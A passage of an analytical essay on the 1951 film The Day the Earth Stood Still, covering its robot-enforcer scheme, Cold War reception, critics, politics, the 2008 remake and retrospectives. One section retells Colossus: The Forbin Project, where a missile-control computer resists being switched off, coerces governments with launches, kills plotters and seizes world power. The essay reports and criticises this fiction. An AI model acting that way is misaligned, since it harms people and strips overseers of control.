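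But Skoble's reading creates a problem for the deterrent. Helen has no rank in Klaatu's organization, and she learned the phrase in a taxi. If it works for anyone who says it, an aggressor could learn it too. If Gort listens to her because he judges that she brings a message from Klaatu, he is using discretion rather than responding automatically. Even Klaatu does not seem to know what Gort will do, which is strange if Gort follows a fixed rule.

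The story also depends on the fail-safe phrase. Without it, by Klaatu's account, Gort might have destroyed Earth because a few soldiers shot him. Klaatu then recommends an automatic system, even though the phrase has just saved Earth from the kind of mistake that such a system cannot correct.

### Does Klaatu speak for the robots?

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the robots the "true masters". Klaes wonders whether the machines run everything and use Klaatu as a front because his human face puts people at ease. This would bring back the ending of Bates's story, in which the robot turns out to be the master. A University of Michigan course page takes the opposite view, that the screenwriters put the man above the robot, perhaps out of anxiety about being conquered.

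Each view fits part of the film. Gort opens the ship and stands guard when Klaatu tells him to, and Klaatu's last words in the film are an order to him, "Gort, berenga." Klaatu also says that his people made the robots, and nothing in the film contradicts him. Yet the robots would destroy those people if they ever turned to war, and the people have given up any right to object. Gort serves Klaatu from day to day but has authority over him in matters of war, and could kill him for breaking the peace. Klaatu openly describes this arrangement to the scientists and recommends it.

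Joseph Sargent's *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is about whether a machine with that much power would stay within its limits. The American government gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer, Colossus, and seals it inside a mountain so nobody can interfere with it. The reasoning is close to Klaatu's, that a machine will not panic and enemies will know the machine cannot be persuaded. Colossus soon discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. The computers merge, kill people who plot against them, and take over the world. Colossus promises to end war, famine and disease. Booker notes that the film treats its rule as a horrifying tyranny even though Colossus seems devoted to the good of humanity.

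Like the robot police, Colossus begins with a limited job, an automatic response and protection against anyone who might switch it off. The protection removes the limit, because Colossus has to keep working to prevent war. It therefore treats every attempt to disable it as an attack, and has to watch anyone who might try. Klaatu never says whether his robots would regard an effort to revoke their power as aggression. If they would, "matters of aggression" could include a great deal of politics.

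In its review of the film, the podcast Data Skeptic disputes that a logical machine would behave like this. Such a machine would compare its options by the value of each result and the chance of achieving it, and cooperating with humans is less risky than subduing them. The podcast suggests that writers prefer a machine too strong to need anyone's cooperation because it makes a better story. That may be so, but Klaatu's robots are also that strong, and he presents their strength as the whole point of having them.

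Sargent's *Colossus* shows people living under their machine, whereas Wise's audience has only Klaatu's word for what life is like on the other planets. At the end, the computer tells its designer, Forbin, that he will come to love it in time, and Forbin answers, "Never." In Wise's film, the scientists in Washington say nothing, and the ship leaves before anyone can ask Klaatu a question.

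## How was the film received in the Cold War and since?

Fox released the film in September 1951, when American troops were fighting in Korea and the studios were refusing work to people they suspected of Communist sympathies. Blaustein said openly that he wanted to promote a "strong United Nations". Rosenbaum (2008), in *Washington Paranoia from the Left and Right*, traces some of the film's politics to Blaustein's complaint that everyday terms such as "peace offensive" were absurd. Americans used that term for Soviet peace campaigns, and it could make a call for peace sound like an attack.

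### The army and the blacklist

Wise recalled that the Defense Department read the script and refused to take part. Its officials had an obvious reason, since American soldiers shoot a peaceful visitor twice in the film. Accounts differ on who then supplied the tanks. Booker credits the Virginia National Guard, which was reportedly happy to help. The museum at Fort Meade, an army base in Maryland, credits the 3rd Armored Cavalry Regiment, then stationed there, and one tank in the film carries that regiment's "Brave Rifles" insignia. The insignia is good evidence for the museum's account, but the regiment was part of the regular army, under the department that had refused. Nobody seems to have explained how it came to appear in the film.

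Sam Jaffe, who plays Professor Barnhardt, was a bigger problem for the studio. In June 1950 the anti-Communist newsletter *Counterattack* published *Red Channels*, a booklet that named him among 151 people in broadcasting and entertainment whom it linked to Communist causes. Booker says the film's casting director asked for another actor. According to Scifist, Blaustein answered that he would make the film with Jaffe or not at all, and Zanuck agreed to keep Jaffe. Blaustein considered Jaffe "a moderate republican". Jaffe did not appear in another American film for seven years.

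The part of Barnhardt was itself provocative. With his wild hair and faith in scientists, he is plainly modeled on Albert Einstein, who had published the essay "Why Socialism?" in 1949 and campaigned against the arms race. Six years after the film, scientists from both sides of the Cold War did begin to meet at the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of a manifesto Einstein signed shortly before he died.

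### The reviews of 1951

TCM lists openings in New York on September 18 and in Los Angeles on September 28, though some sources give only the later date. Bosley Crowther named the Mayfair Theatre in his *New York Times* review of September 19, which supports September 18 for New York.

Crowther disliked both the message and the robot. He called the film "tepid entertainment", complained that a man from Mars was delivering "a preachment on political morality", and found Gort "oddly unmenacing". The last complaint is the most serious, because a viewer who finds Gort harmless has no reason to take seriously Klaatu's closing warning that robots like him could burn the Earth. The preview audience in Inglewood had gasped at Gort, so not everyone shared Crowther's reaction. But even Scifist, who gives the film ten out of ten, admits that Gort wobbles when he walks and that his suit creases at the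 knee.

The trade papers reviewed the film more favorably. *Variety*'s reviewer thought the story had enough suspense that "only seldom does its moralistic wordiness get in the way". *Harrison's Reports*, a paper for cinema owners, called it by far the best science fiction picture yet. Its reviewer praised the special effects and felt he was watching a real event, though he found the theme "admittedly fantastic". *Startling Stories*, a pulp magazine whose readers knew the genre well, also liked the realism.

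The *Los Angeles Times* reviewer praised the film's seriousness but noted "certain subversive elements". That phrase was loaded in 1951 because the House Un-American Activities Committee had reopened its hearings on Communists in Hollywood that March.

A student reviewer embraced the message more warmly than any of them. In The Harvard Crimson's *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), published on October 13, the reviewer wrote that the film draws an unpleasant contrast between the United States and "another land where people are really free". The reviewer said that Klaatu's planet has done away with war, but did not explain how or mention Gort. The people there live under robots they can never dismiss, and leaving this out allowed the reviewer to admire their freedom.

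In France, Pierre Kast reviewed the film for *Cahiers du Cinéma*, then a new magazine, calling it "almost literally stunning" and the most improbable American production since Charles Chaplin's *Monsieur Verdoux*. He also praised its "moral relativism", which is odd praise for a film that ends with one absolute rule and a fixed penalty, unless Kast meant that Klaatu, as an outsider, takes no side in Earth's quarrels. Kast later directed two science fiction films.

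Later critics objected more sharply to the robot police. In *Science Fiction in the Cinema* (1970), John Baxter wrote that Klaatu's solution "sounds alarmingly Fascist", and John Brosnan made a similar charge in 1978. Baxter still thought the film was one of the most entertaining science fiction films Hollywood had attempted.

### Earnings and honours

The film brought Fox $1.85 million in rentals from the United States and Canada, the 52nd highest total of the year. Rentals are the distributor's share of ticket sales, roughly half at the time, so audiences paid about $3.7 million. The rentals were nearly twice the budget, though Fox also had to pay for prints and advertising. Scifist's "moderate success" fits these figures better than Booker's description of the film as a box-office success.

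The Hollywood Foreign Press Association gave the film a special Golden Globe for promoting international understanding and nominated Bernard Herrmann's score. The film received no Oscar nominations. Booker suspects that its politics may have counted against it, but he allows that its genre might have been enough. *Destination Moon*, whose politics were orthodox, had won the Oscar for special effects a year earlier. But that film had far more effects to reward than *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, in which Wise shows the world stopping with a few shots of stalled machines.

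Opinion of the film has since become much more favorable than Crowther's. The *New York Times* later put it on its list of the best 1,000 movies, and in 1995 the Library of Congress chose it for the National Film Registry, its list of American films worth preserving. In 2008 the American Film Institute polled more than 1,500 people in the film world, who ranked it fifth among science fiction films. Patricia Neal, who plays Helen, struggled to keep a straight face during shooting but later called it the best science fiction film ever made.

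### Whose politics?

Rosenbaum calls the film "an archetypal liberal parable" and pairs it with Leo McCarey's *My Son John* (1952), in which a mother discovers that her favourite son is a Communist agent. He says that Wise's film demonizes Cold Warriors, while McCarey's demonizes Communists. Rosenbaum argues that Wise was not exaggerating the panic, and points to the well-known radio commentator Gabriel Heatter, who plays himself in the film and urges listeners to hunt Klaatu down like a wild animal. Heatter may simply have enjoyed being in a film, but he evidently did not expect the speech to embarrass him.

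Booker finds more evidence among the minor characters. Mrs. Barley, a lodger at the boarding house, suspects that the visitor comes from somewhere on Earth, "and you know where I mean." The radio reporter who interviews Klaatu in the crowd cuts him off as soon as he speaks against fear. Tom, who betrays Klaatu, hopes to become famous for it and tells Helen, "I don't care about the rest of the world." The film has no Communist villain, and Americans do all the damage out of fear or ambition.

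Critics disagree about how far left the film is. Peter Biskind calls it "left-wing sci-fi" and argues that the genre seemed so remote from real life that film-makers could say what they liked. Booker thinks he exaggerates, because nothing in the film favours the Soviet Union, and Zanuck, who approved it, was a Republican. Booker prefers the view of James Shaw, who interviewed Wise, North and Blaustein and in 1998 called the film a "rational response to the McCarthy era" that came out of New Deal politics. *Peaceful alien or communist threat?*, a review in the Australian socialist paper *Green Left*, goes further than Biskind and blames the first shooting on "knee-jerk US imperialism", though the shot came from one startled soldier.

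Blaustein's phrase about a strong United Nations, which the critic J. Hoberman quoted in the *New York Times* in 2008, supports a different reading, in which the film argues for collective security, where states promise to act together against any of them that attacks another. This reading fits the closing speech very well, but it makes the film less pacifist than the *Crimson*'s reviewer thought, because the United Nations was fighting a war in Korea in 1951. The Security Council had been able to call for South Korea's defence only because the Soviet delegate was staying away in protest and could not use his veto. Klaatu's robots might be compared to a Security Council in which no member has a veto.

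The American Bernard Baruch had already proposed something similar to the United Nations in June 1946. Under his plan, atomic energy would come under international control, and any country that broke the rules would face swift punishment, with no veto to protect it. He told the delegates that they had to choose between world peace and world destruction, much as Klaatu tells the scientists. The Soviet Union objected that the United States would keep its own bombs until the system was working.

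The Soviet objection helps explain how the film can be read as a defence of American power, as Mark Jancovich reads it. Klaatu brings overwhelming weapons, says they serve only peace, and threatens to use them on anyone who disagrees. American officials spoke of their own arsenal in much the same way. Klaatu also lands in Washington and takes his message to no other capital, which Rosenbaum considers the film's most dated and naive feature.

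But Klaatu says the robots would punish his own people too, whereas the United States never offered to let its bombs be used against itself. The Defense Department's refusal is also weak evidence against Jancovich's reading, since officials could object to scenes of soldiers shooting Klaatu without caring what the film implied about the state. The collective security reading has the best evidence, because it rests on Blaustein's stated intentions and Klaatu's speech. It is also compatible with Rosenbaum's reading, since a liberal in 1951 could hate the blacklist and still want the United Nations to have an army.

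### Reagan's alien threat

When Ronald Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in 1985, he suggested that their countries would cooperate if aliens threatened the Earth. Two years later he told the United Nations that he sometimes thought about "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" in the face of such a threat. Lou Cannon, Reagan's biographer, and Colin Powell, one of his national security advisers, believed that Reagan got the idea from *The Day the Earth Stood Still*.

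Both men knew Reagan well, and he was a former film actor who often drew on films, so the film may well have been in his mind. But their claim is a guess, the evidence for it is thin, and the idea does not match the film closely. In Reagan's version, an outside enemy makes the nations forget their quarrels. In the film, a saucer lands in Washington and the world's leaders still cannot agree on where to meet. Klaatu threatens Earth because of its quarrels, and the film ends before anyone has settled them. Reagan could have found a closer match in Theodore Sturgeon's "Unite and Conquer", which *Astounding*, the magazine that had published Bates's story, printed in 1948. In Sturgeon's story, a scientist fakes an alien attack to bring the nations together.

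### The 2008 remake

Klaes reports that Ray Bradbury wrote an outline for a sequel, but nobody filmed it. Fox released a remake in December 2008, directed by Scott Derrickson, with Keanu Reeves as Klaatu and Jennifer Connelly as Helen, who is a scientist in this version.

The new robot is 28 feet tall, according to Scifist, and his body is a swarm of tiny machines that can break apart and devour whatever it meets, including people. The first Gort is more selective, aiming at a rifle and sparing the man holding it.

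The remake also changes Earth's offence. The day before it opened, Begley (2008), in *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, quoted Reeves's Klaatu: "this planet is dying; the human race is killing it." He has come to save the Earth by getting rid of its people. Christianity Today had argued that the world now faced other dangers and that an alien could reasonably return with other warnings.

The 2008 remake changes humanity's offence, which undoes much of the original scheme. In 1951 Klaatu threatens punishment only if Earth's violence spreads into space, whereas in 2008 he judges people for what they do on Earth. He also passes sentence instead of giving a warning, so deterrence plays no part.

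The robot's power is also revocable in the 2008 remake. Klaatu changes his mind after spending time with Helen and her stepson, and he stops the swarm himself. Baylor University's *The Day the Earth Stood Still (Scott Derrickson, 2008)* attributes the reprieve to a child's capacity, "and hence all of us, to change for the better." The remake is more merciful than the original in one respect, since Klaatu can be persuaded, but it also leaves humanity's survival to one visitor's opinion. The worldwide blackout, which lasts half an hour in the 1951 film, comes at the end of the remake as a condition of survival, with no sign of when the power will return.

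Most critics disliked the remake. Booker blames weaknesses in the storytelling, and the *Green Left* reviewer thought the original "many times better". Time's critic admired the 1951 film for telling a simple story with a firm moral and few special effects, in contrast to the remake, whose 28-foot robot turns into a swarm. Staniforth (2026) has since defended the remake in *Keanu Reeves' Most Divisive Sci-Fi Movie Remake Deserves Another Look*, and thinks Reeves's famously deadpan delivery suited the part particularly well.

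### The film at 75

When the 1951 film turned 75 in September 2026, many writers still saw it first as a warning about nuclear danger. Rojo (2026), in *El día que la Tierra se detuvo*, an article for the Mexican newspaper *Excélsior*, called the warning still valid and described Klaatu and Gort facing a humanity divided by atomic weapons. Edwards (2026), in *'The Day the Earth Stood Still' at 75*, likewise thought the film was still relevant.

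In *Making the Earth Stand Still and Listen* (The Attic, 2026), Bruce Watson describes how Americans joked about the bomb in 1951, with atomic cocktails in bars and a song called "Atom Bomb Baby", and presents Wise's film as the one that took the bomb seriously. He wrongly says that the first H-bomb had destroyed a Pacific atoll some months before the film came out. The United States did not test a full-scale H-bomb until November 1952, so audiences in 1951 heard about planets reduced to cinders before anyone had exploded a weapon of that size.

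In *The Day the Earth Stood Still (1951)*, a five-star review for the website Frame Rated, Dean (2026) puts more emphasis on fear. He thinks the film may be more relevant now than in 1951 because people still stir up paranoia for political advantage, and that it has lasted because its allegory is flexible enough to fit new circumstances. The remake supports this view, since Derrickson was able to replace the bomb with the environment and keep most of the plot.

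Dean is less convincing about Klaatu himself. He suggests that Klaatu holds out his gift so carelessly because guns are unfamiliar where he comes from. Klaatu may never have seen a pistol, but he knows about weapons, since he travelled to Earth with a robot that can melt a tank.
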